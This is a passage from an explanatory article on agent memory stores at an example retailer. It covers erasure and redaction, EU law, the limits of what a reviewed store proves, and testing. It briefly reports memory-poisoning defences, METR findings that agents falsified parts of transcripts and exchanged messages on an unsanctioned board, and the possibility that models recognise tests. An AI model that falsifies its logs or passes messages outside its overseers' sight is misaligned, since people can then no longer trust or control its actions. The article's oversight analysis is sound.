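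In one of the five attack settings, a separate program that screens retrieved text for hidden instructions did much better than MAPLE-Guard with the Gemma model, with 60.5% correct results against 33.3%. Combining the two gave a higher share of correct results than either alone in both settings where the researchers tried it. In one of those settings, however, failures involving planted entries were more common with the combination (1.7%) than with MAPLE-Guard alone (0.7%). Without any attack, adding MAPLE-Guard usually did little harm, changing the share of correct results by between −1.5 and +7.0 percentage points.

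For the retailer, the most practical place to add protection is promotion, when an entry moves from an agent's private store to the shared one. Most of what the forty agents note in a day never needs to be shared, so a program can screen the few entries they propose, and a person can approve those about money.

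## Deleting learned information and keeping an audit record

An entry that a person has approved may still need to be deleted later because the customer it describes wants it removed. Deleting the entry stops agents from reading it there, but by then the store, the logs and other entries may contain copies.

Suppose a customer tells one of the retailer's agents on 3 June that she is recovering from a hip operation and can't carry parcels upstairs. The agent saves this as /customers/anna-berg/health.md. On 20 June she asks the retailer to erase it, and an employee deletes the entry the same day.

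### Where the detail remains

Deleting the entry does not delete its old versions, because in Anthropic's service they belong to the store, not the entry. The service normally keeps a version for 30 days after it is written, so the text of 3 June lasts until at least 3 July. Anthropic commits to keeping versions that long, but not to deleting them promptly afterwards. The service also keeps the recent versions of a live entry, however old they are. If the employee had edited out the sentence about the operation instead of deleting the entry, the old text might have stayed in the history for years.

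The customer's words are in the transcript of the 3 June session. If six later sessions opened the entry, its text is in their transcripts too. Anthropic generally deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, but transcripts of agent sessions persist until the operator deletes them.

Consolidation adds more copies. The new store that a dream produces may also contain the entry, and Anthropic archives the dream's transcript when the dream ends. A later dream that reads the 3 June session could also record the detail again after the employee has deleted it.

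Derived entries are harder to find. By 20 June, a delivery agent might have combined the entry with the customer's order history and written "Someone is home all day at 14 Mill Lane". A search for her name or for "operation" would miss this new entry. An employee can use dependency links and activity logs to find it, but only while those records exist.

Anthropic documents a similar gap in Claude Tag, a product that lets its model work inside the office chat program Slack. According to Anthropic's *Data lifecycle and deletion*, deleting a channel also deletes its transcripts and memory, but not the notes the model saved from a public channel to the shared workspace memory. If somebody tells the model to forget an entry, the model stops reading it, but earlier versions remain in storage. Deleting a message in Slack doesn't remove it from a transcript that already includes it.

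Other copies are outside the agent service. If the retailer has built its own search index, the index may contain the text and a vector computed from it, and the retailer has to delete both. Anthropic advises customers who want a longer history to export versions, but redacting a version in the service won't change an exported file. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that activity data sent to an outside monitoring service falls under that service's retention rules. Anthropic may also keep a session's inputs and outputs for up to two years if its safety systems flag the session.

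Backups can keep a deleted detail for a while. For Claude Tag, Anthropic says only that copies may remain for "a limited period". Restoring a backup can also bring a deleted entry back.

If the retailer has trained a model on its logs, the most dependable remedy is to withdraw that model and retrain from a version that wasn't trained on the transcript. Anthropic says it doesn't train on retained data without the customer's express permission, so the retailer mainly has to check its own projects and those of its other suppliers.

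### Switching memory off in Gemini

Google's assistant Gemini also keeps what it remembers separate from the conversations it learned from. Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* describes a memory summary that Google is rolling out to paying users in the US. The summary lists the major details Gemini has gathered about the user, who can rewrite or delete any line. Gemini keeps a dated record of these edits.

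Turning off memory stops Gemini from saving new facts but doesn't delete what it has already learned. The user has to remove old facts through the summary and delete the underlying chats in a separate Activity menu. A third setting controls whether Google saves chats to the account, and when it is off, chats disappear after 72 hours.

If a user deletes a line but keeps the chat, Gemini may still retain the fact. The summary covers only major details, so it may also omit facts that Gemini retains. An operator of Anthropic's stores can check more completely by listing the actual entries, but this doesn't cover the transcripts.

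Gemini's users can at least see a list, but the retailer's customers can't open its knowledge store. *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions* (Frazier and Joseph, 2025) describes a harder case, in which an agent infers something about a person from conversations with other people. That person may not know there is anything to erase.

### What redaction removes

An employee of the retailer can redact an old version before it expires. Redaction empties some of the version's fields and leaves the others. The table shows how this would affect the customer's entry, based on the list in Anthropic's *Redact a Memory Version*.

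| Field | Before redaction | After redaction |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The sentence about the hip operation | Empty |
| Path | /customers/anna-berg/health.md | Empty |
| Size and hash | Both computed from the text | Empty |
| Version, entry and store numbers | Present | Unchanged |
| Operation and time | Created, 3 June, 14:20 | Unchanged |
| Author | Session 3102 | Unchanged |
| Redaction | None | Time, and who redacted it |

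The path must be removed because it contains the customer's name. The hash could also reveal the detail, because someone who suspected what a short entry said could hash each likely sentence and check for a match.

The service won't redact the current version of a live entry, so the employee must first delete the entry or write a new version, then redact each old version that contains the detail. Deleting an entry also creates a version, which has no text but still shows the path until someone redacts it, so it is better to keep customers' names out of paths. Anthropic gives agents no way to redact, which also prevents a manipulated agent from using redaction to hide what it wrote.

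### What an investigator loses

Suppose that on 12 June an agent opened the customer's entry and told the courier to leave a $900 television at her door without a signature. The television disappeared. An investigator wants to know whether the entry contained a reason to waive the signature or the agent misread the entry.

After redaction, the history still shows that session 3102 created the entry on 3 June, but it no longer contains the entry's text. The investigator can't rerun the case with the old text or determine whether the note was badly written or the agent misread it. If a copy turns up in an export, the service has no hash to confirm that it matches the original. If the employee has deleted the transcript of 12 June, the record that the agent opened the entry is also gone.

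Redaction also empties the whole text of a version. If an agent had put the customer's operation and the false refund rule in one entry, erasing the mention of the operation would also destroy the evidence about the rule. This is a good reason to give each customer a separate store. The retailer could then delete that store with all its entries and versions in one command, but it would lose the record of who wrote what, which redaction preserves, though it takes longer.

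Before redacting text, an employee can write a neutral description of it, such as "Version 1 concerned delivery to the ground floor and didn't mention signatures". This answers the investigator's main question without naming the operation. The description is weaker evidence than the original because readers have to trust whoever wrote it, so a second employee should check it against the original before the redaction.

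### Erasure under the GDPR

In the EU, the customer can rely on Article 17 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). It requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to erase the data "without undue delay" if one of six grounds applies. For example, the data may no longer be necessary for its original purpose, it may have been used unlawfully, or the customer may have withdrawn consent where no other legal basis exists. In this example the retailer is the controller, and Anthropic processes the data on its behalf.

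The duty has exceptions, including for data needed for legal claims or to meet the controller's legal obligations. Each exception applies only as far as the data is needed for that purpose. While the dispute over the television is open, the retailer could probably keep the text of the entry as evidence. The dispute would hardly justify leaving the entry where agents can read it, or keeping unrelated notes about the customer's health.

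Article 18 provides an option between normal use and erasure, called restriction. If the customer disputes an entry's accuracy, for example, she can ask the retailer to restrict it while the retailer checks. The retailer may still store the entry, but may otherwise use it only with her consent, for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights, or for important public interests. The retailer could restrict the entry by moving the text to a store that only investigators can open. Restriction is a right the customer has in certain cases, so the retailer can't choose it instead when it owes her erasure.

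Under Article 19, the retailer must also report the erasure to everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. These recipients would include a courier who received the note.

Redaction resembles a solution proposed in a case about paper records. A man who had left the Catholic Church asked the Diocese of Ghent to erase him from its baptismal register, and the diocese crossed out his details but left them readable. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) summarises the opinion that Advocate General Laila Medina, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, gave on 1 October 2026. She wrote that if the national court finds that erasure is due, the Church must obscure the identifying details but may keep the date and place of the baptism, provided they no longer identify him.

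The opinion isn't binding, but the same test is useful for a redacted version. The retailer's order system may still link "Session 3102, 3 June, 14:20" to the customer, even though the entry looks anonymous.

The rules may change, because on 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed a negotiating position that would simplify how organisations handle "unfounded or excessive" requests. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, talks begin once the European Parliament agrees its own position.

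### A deletion in order

The order matters because some steps destroy the clues that others need.

1. Decide whether a legal claim or duty requires any of the text. If so, copy only that part to a store that no agent uses, and note the reason and a date for reviewing it.
2. List every copy while the text still exists: versions, transcripts, derived entries, stores produced by consolidation, search indexes, exports and training data.
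3. Stop running sessions that have opened the entry, and pause consolidation, so that no agent writes the detail back.
4. Delete the entry from every live store, and delete or rewrite derived entries that reveal the detail.
5. Redact each old version that contains it, including versions whose path names the customer.
6. Delete the transcripts that contain it, including those of consolidation passes, unless step 1 requires them.
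7. Remove the text and its vector from search indexes, delete exported copies, and inform outside recipients.
8. Find out when the backups expire. Keep a list of the deleted entries' numbers, and delete those entries again after any restoration.
9. Withdraw or retrain any model trained on the transcripts.
10. Search for the customer's name and the detail, and ask a test agent what it knows about her. Record what was removed, when and by whom, without repeating the detail.

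### Logging and oversight under the AI Act

EU law also requires records for some agents. Article 12 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which the Act defines mainly by their use. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification.

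Article 12 sets no retention period for the logs, but Articles 19 and 26 of the Act as adopted in 2024 require keeping them for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. An operator who relied only on a 30-day version history could therefore fall short of that minimum.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, guard against automation bias, and override or stop it. A readable store can help people understand the system's limits, but it doesn't give them a way to interrupt a payment.

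These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment. For AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, they start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

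*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies common agents by what they do. Agents that screen job applications or assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk. A customer-service agent is high-risk only if it is part of credit or insurance decisions, so the retailer's refund agents would normally fall outside these duties, though the GDPR still applies to them. The classification dates from April 2026, before the amendments, so an operator should check it against the current text.

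In their legal analysis, Nannini and colleagues also conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. A store's version history makes only part of this drift traceable, because it records changes to entries but not to the model. The Act also requires risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity, which a version history cannot provide.

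If the retailer let an agent screen job applicants and save notes about them, it would need a separate assessment of that whole system, even if the agent used the same kind of store as the refund agents.

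## Judging what a reviewed store guarantees

An assessor who has to judge a whole system will probably start with the store, because people can read it. If the store turns out to be in good order, it's tempting to draw four conclusions at once:

- The log is intact.
- The entries are true.
- Agents use the entries as readers understand them.
- Nothing outside the store drives the agents' behaviour.

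Each conclusion needs its own evidence, and a reviewed store supplies much more of it for some than for others.

| Claim | What would establish it | What a reviewed store provides | What can still go wrong at the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log is intact | A record that agents can't alter, checked against an independent one | A fixed history of each entry, for as long as the service keeps it | A session log lists a step that the agent didn't take |
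| The entries are true | A comparison of each entry with an authority outside the store | Approval of the entries somebody read, on the day they read them | The courier changes its claims form a day later |
| Agents use the entries as readers understand them | Tests with and without the entry | A record of which sessions opened which entry | An agent reads the $50 limit and pays $180 |
| Nothing outside the store drives behaviour | A system with no other source of decisions | Nothing | A new model applies the same limit differently |

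### What the records can prove

Access rules and version histories support narrow guarantees. If a session has read-only access to the refund policy, the retailer knows that this session didn't change the policy through the attached folder, but an employee or a session with write access could have. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, the service records who performed an operation when it happens and doesn't update that record later. The retailer can therefore establish that session 2217 saved a certain text at a certain time.

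The log of an agent's session is a separate record, and it can be wrong from the start. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined transcripts from a large group of OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. Making such a transcript unalterable would only preserve the falsehood. To detect it, the retailer would need a record that its agents can't influence, such as the bank's list of refunds.

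Restoring an old version of an entry also has a narrow effect, because it doesn't reverse what agents have already done. Suppose 60 of the 120 sessions that retrieved the false refund rule each paid $180 without approval. After an employee corrects entry 831, customers still have the $10,800, and the agents' promises are still in their inboxes. The version history shows when the false rule was in force, which helps with the clean-up, but somebody still has to find each payment and decide whether to ask for the money back.

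Approval can be weaker evidence of truth than it seems. It shows that somebody accepted a text on a certain day, and people who approve hundreds of entries tend to read them less closely. A reviewer can confirm the refund limit only by checking the finance department's policy, and a claims form only by asking the courier. If the reviewer records the source and date of the check, the record supports a limited claim, such as that entry 831 matched the policy on 18 May.

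The records are least informative about how agents use an entry. The retailer can tell that an agent opened the refund limit. But Zhao and colleagues found that agents often ignore condensed lessons, so only a test can show whether the limit affected the decision.

### Four agents with the same store

The learning formula, y = π_θ(x, M(x)), makes clear why no amount of reading can establish the last claim in the table. Retrieval and tools become visible if R stands for the retrieval procedure, T for what the tools do with the output, and e for the effect in the world:

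e = T(π_θ(x, R(x, M)))

A reviewer who has read the whole store has checked only M. The weights θ, the retrieval procedure R and the tools T can each change M's effect while M stays the same. In this invented example, four agents share one store with the correct $50 refund limit, and each receives the same request for a $180 refund.

| Agent | What is different | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | The agent reads the limit and asks a manager |
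| B | A newer model (θ) | The agent reads the limit, treats the customer's complaint as an exception, and pays |
| C | A search that returns three entries instead of ten (R) | The limit ranks ninth, so the agent never receives it, and pays |
| D | An extra tool for issuing store credit (T) | The agent decides that the limit covers only refunds, and issues $180 in credit |

A review of the store would give the same result for all four. Likewise, the test of a corrected entry applies only to the combination of model, search settings and tools the retailer used. The retailer should record that combination with the test result and repeat the test when any part of it changes, even if the store itself has not changed.

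### When the readable rules are the whole policy

Some systems have no other source of decisions. MYCIN was one, and a decision tree is a simpler example. It consists of yes-or-no questions about the current situation, such as "Is the ball to the left of the paddle?", and each path through the questions ends in an action. A computer that runs the tree does exactly what the tree prescribes.

The difficulty is finding a good tree, because neural networks are much easier to train for complicated tasks. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, addressed this with an algorithm called VIPER, which trains a tree to imitate a network that already performs well:

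1. The network plays a game, and the program records each situation and the network's action.
2. A standard learning method fits a tree to these records.
3. The tree plays and gets into situations that the network never met. The program looks up what the network would have done in them and adds this to the records.
4. The program fits a new tree, giving more weight to situations where a wrong action is costly.
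5. After many rounds, it keeps the best tree.

The weight of a situation s is

w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the network takes action a and then plays as usual. V(s) is the expected total if it also chooses its usual action now. Suppose the ball is about to pass the paddle, and the usual move leads to 10 more points while the worst move leads to none. The weight is then 10. If the ball is far away, the worst move may still lead to 9.9 points, so the weight is only 0.1. Most of the tree's questions can therefore be about the moments that decide the game. For a perfect score in the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (questions and final actions), while an older method without these weights needed 7,967.

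VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes for a simplified Pong in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that the tree never loses. They described the tree and the ball's movement as formulas and used a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying such formulas. The solver looked for a starting position in the upper half of the screen from which the ball would not return there within 40 steps. If no such position exists, the ball always returns to the upper half, where the same argument applies again, so the tree never loses.

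The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers located the bad decision in the tree and added a single node that chose a safer action. They ran the solver again, and in under five seconds it proved that the repaired tree never loses.

The proof covers only the tree. The original network didn't have this fault, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it had others. An operator who extracts readable rules from a model but keeps running the model has therefore proved nothing about the system in use.

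VIPER's guarantees also apply only to a narrow range of problems. The program must receive the situation as a short list of numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, and proving that the tree never loses requires exact knowledge of how the world responds. The researchers lacked that knowledge for the real Atari game, so they could check only how far certain situations could change before the tree chose a different action. For a simulated running robot, the tree grew to 9,757 nodes and still scored slightly below the network. A customer's message about a damaged sofa isn't a short list of numbers, and nobody has formulas for what the customer will do next.

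### Shorter rules and missing requirements

In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) criticize VIPER because a tree with thousands of nodes is readable only in principle, and they extract short Python programs instead. In the submarine game Seaquest, a trained player collected divers but rarely brought them to the surface, because the game gave it points for killing enemies and none for rescuing divers. The researchers added one line that sends the submarine up once it has a diver, and the share of games with at least one rescue rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. But programs of up to 64 nodes failed on two simulated walking and hopping robots.

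Another way to shorten a tree is to accept slightly worse performance. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set the largest acceptable loss, ε. In the paper's example, a robot crosses a hillside full of obstacles and has a 10% chance of sliding south at every move. An exact tree had 33 nodes. Leaving out decisions that don't affect the result reduced it to 21, and accepting a success probability up to 0.001 below the best possible reduced it to five. The five-node tree is easy to follow, sending the robot up to the edge, then right, then down. The tool guarantees that the loss stays within ε, but it needs a formal model of the environment, including all its probabilities.

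Even a complete proof covers only the requirements that somebody wrote down. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that control the rolling of hot steel. They proved three safety properties for all 174 programs, including that a program never rolls a slab thinner than its target. Yet the best program got stuck on 5 of 42 unfamiliar jobs. In one, it had to reduce a slab from 5.400015 mm to 2 mm, which was 0.000015 mm more than the machine's limit of 3.4 mm per pass. The program requested a 0.5 mm pass first, but the simulated machine didn't carry out passes below 1 mm, so the program repeated the same request until time ran out.

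The program had never broken a safety rule, and no rule required it to make progress. Before Siboni and colleagues repaired the checking software, it had wrongly certified another property for 63 programs, including the best one.

The retailer's payment program is a small system of this kind. A programmer could prove that it never pays more than $50 without a valid approval number. But a program that refused every refund would meet this requirement too, so the retailer must also require it to pay the refunds that managers approve.

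### What a reader of the store can't see

A language model's habits from training don't appear in any entry in the store. A Pong player can pick up such a habit because the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their heights are 99.9% correlated. The player can learn to watch the paddle instead of the ball, and it then plays well until it meets an opponent that stands still after returning the ball. Kohler and colleagues could see this habit in their readable program, where one of six conditions used the opponent's position. They substituted the ball's position, and the program coped with both opponents. If the retailer's model tends to give in to customers who threaten to complain, a reviewer won't find a line in the store that shows it.

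Entries that are harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination. Suppose one entry lets customers change their delivery address by chat, and another tells agents to send replacements for lost parcels to the latest address without a signature. A reviewer might reasonably approve both. A thief with someone else's order number could then change the address, report the parcel lost and collect the replacement.

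A store of 10,000 entries has about 167 billion possible groups of three, so nobody can check them all. It's more practical to gather the entries that relate to one sensitive action, such as sending goods without a signature, and work out what an agent could do if it followed all of them.

A text, even code, may also have a different effect from the one a reader expects. The best steel program has a branch labelled conservative, which splits the last reduction into two passes. The branch never runs, because an earlier line handles every case that would reach it. An engineer who read only the branch would think the program is more cautious than it is.

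Prose is less predictable because no fixed procedure determines how a model will act on it. A manager who writes "small refunds need no approval" may be thinking of $20, while the model applies the rule to $200. To check for this, the manager can write down the right decision for refunds of $20, $49, $51 and $180 and see whether the agent makes the same decisions. Text can also contain characters that the model receives but a screen doesn't display, which software can remove.

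Finally, agents may pass information through channels that the operator doesn't know about. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. This was one incident at one developer, so it shows that this can happen on a large scale, but not how often.

This can happen without any agent at the retailer intending it. One agent might write "approved, under $500" in an order's comment field, and another might read it a week later and treat it as a rule. Customer records, support tickets and file names can also carry text between agents, and correcting the store wouldn't change any of it.

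Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider's basic task under EU law is to make a full inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people affected. The same inventory would help the retailer look for unofficial channels, by listing every place where one agent can write and another can read. Technical restrictions can close some of these places. In Anthropic's service, for example, the file system stops an agent from creating an extra folder beside its attached stores, but that restriction doesn't extend to the retailer's order system.

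### Changing the weights

Editing the weights directly could change habits that no entry in the store controls. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) tests a version of this on small networks, in which a language model writes every weight from a description of a task. A program called a model checker then calculates the exact probability that the network meets a stated requirement, and the language model can use the result to improve the weights.

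In all 18 runs, across three simulated environments, the first network already reached the best possible probability. The check still mattered in one case, where a repair based on examples of correct actions raised a network's accuracy to 98.4% but made it break its requirement. The network met the requirement again only after a round of feedback from the model checker. Training the retailer's model on correct refund decisions could likewise make more of its answers correct on average but introduce a new failure in one important case.

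The experiment used small networks and a checker that had a formal model of each environment, so it doesn't show that anyone could edit a large language model this way. Many operators also rent their model from a supplier and can't change its weights. Those who can would need to test for side effects, as they would after any further training.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research examines a model's internal states, the numbers it computes between reading an input and producing an output. A common tool is a probe, a small program trained to detect a piece of information in these numbers. For instance, a probe might detect the $50 limit. If the agent pays $180 anyway, the retailer can rule out that the limit never reached the model's later processing. But a model may carry information that it doesn't use, so a successful probe doesn't prove that the limit influenced the decision.

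Other methods, such as the gradient analysis by Zhao and colleagues, estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the output. Kohler and colleagues point out that methods that highlight influential inputs don't explain how the network uses them. In Pong, such a method could show that the opponent's paddle matters, but an engineer would still have to work out that the player was following it instead of the ball.

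Kohler and colleagues also doubt explanations written by a language model, because a model that describes how a program plays a well-known game may rely on what it already knows about the game. They cite a mathematical result on how hard it is to compute why a system made a decision. A computer can answer some of these questions efficiently for decision trees, but no efficient general method is known for networks with several layers.

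### Testing the whole system

Behavioural tests run the model, store, search and tools together, so they can expose a fault wherever it comes from, but they cover only the situations somebody tries. The faulty 31-node tree had played simplified Pong perfectly before the solver found the starting position from which it failed. Siboni and colleagues ran their steel programs on 207 test inputs, but these did not reveal that the best program broke one of the requirements. However, after all the proofs had succeeded, testing on unfamiliar jobs exposed the program that got stuck.

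A clean result also leaves room for rare failures. If n independent runs produce none, the true failure rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

Even if agents handle 300 test refund requests without error, their rate of wrong payments could be as high as 1%, or one a day at 100 requests a day. This estimate assumes that real requests resemble the test requests and that the model behaves the same way in both settings. The second assumption may not hold if a detail such as a dummy payment system lets the model recognize the test.

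The retailer can supplement tests by studying what agents do in real sessions, but the logs are long and untidy. METR had over a thousand very long transcripts to examine and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) aims to make such analysis more consistent by using a fixed vocabulary of 10 actions, such as planning, retrieving and evaluating, divided into 46 narrower ones. A language model labels passages in the log, and software turns the labels into a profile.

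In samples of 100 logs each, 29.5% of the labels for one programming agent were for executing a step, compared with 17.3% for another. The retailer could use such profiles to notice, for example, that agents check the policy less often since the last consolidation. Such a change would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't identify the cause.

The labels are fairly reliable on the small sample tested. Two researchers independently labelled 20 new sentences, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (read like Fleiss' kappa), was 0.87 for the broad actions and 0.72 for the narrower ones. A language model's agreement with the main human coder was 0.74 and 0.71 respectively. But the method relies partly on what agents write about their own reasoning, and it would label a falsified passage like any other.

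### The case for readable stores

A readable store gives people a specific sentence to argue about, which none of these complements does. A shop assistant who hears that refunds under $500 need no approval can find entry 831, object to it and point to the policy. The manager can reply by opening session 2217. They may still disagree about who is entitled to change the limit, but they are discussing the same words and evidence. If the rule existed only in the weights, the shop assistant could complain about one refund, but nobody could show whether it was an accident or something the model had learned.

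Readable rules also make repairs easier. Earlier researchers had dealt with the Pong player's habit by training a new network with the opponent hidden. Kohler and colleagues replaced one variable in a program, without any training. The program was the whole policy, so they could count on the change taking effect. An edit to a language model's store is less certain to work, but the retailer can test it the same afternoon and rewrite it if agents ignore it.

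Anthropic markets its memory service partly on the ability to trace and reverse what agents learn. Customers can try these operations themselves, so they don't have to rely on Anthropic's word.

A store differs most from training when a mistake has to be reversed. Suppose the retailer had trained its model on May's transcripts, including the false refund rule. It could go back to April's weights, but it would lose anything useful the model had learned in May. Or it could train the model further and then test for side effects. With a store, an employee can correct the one entry and leave the other 9,999 unchanged.
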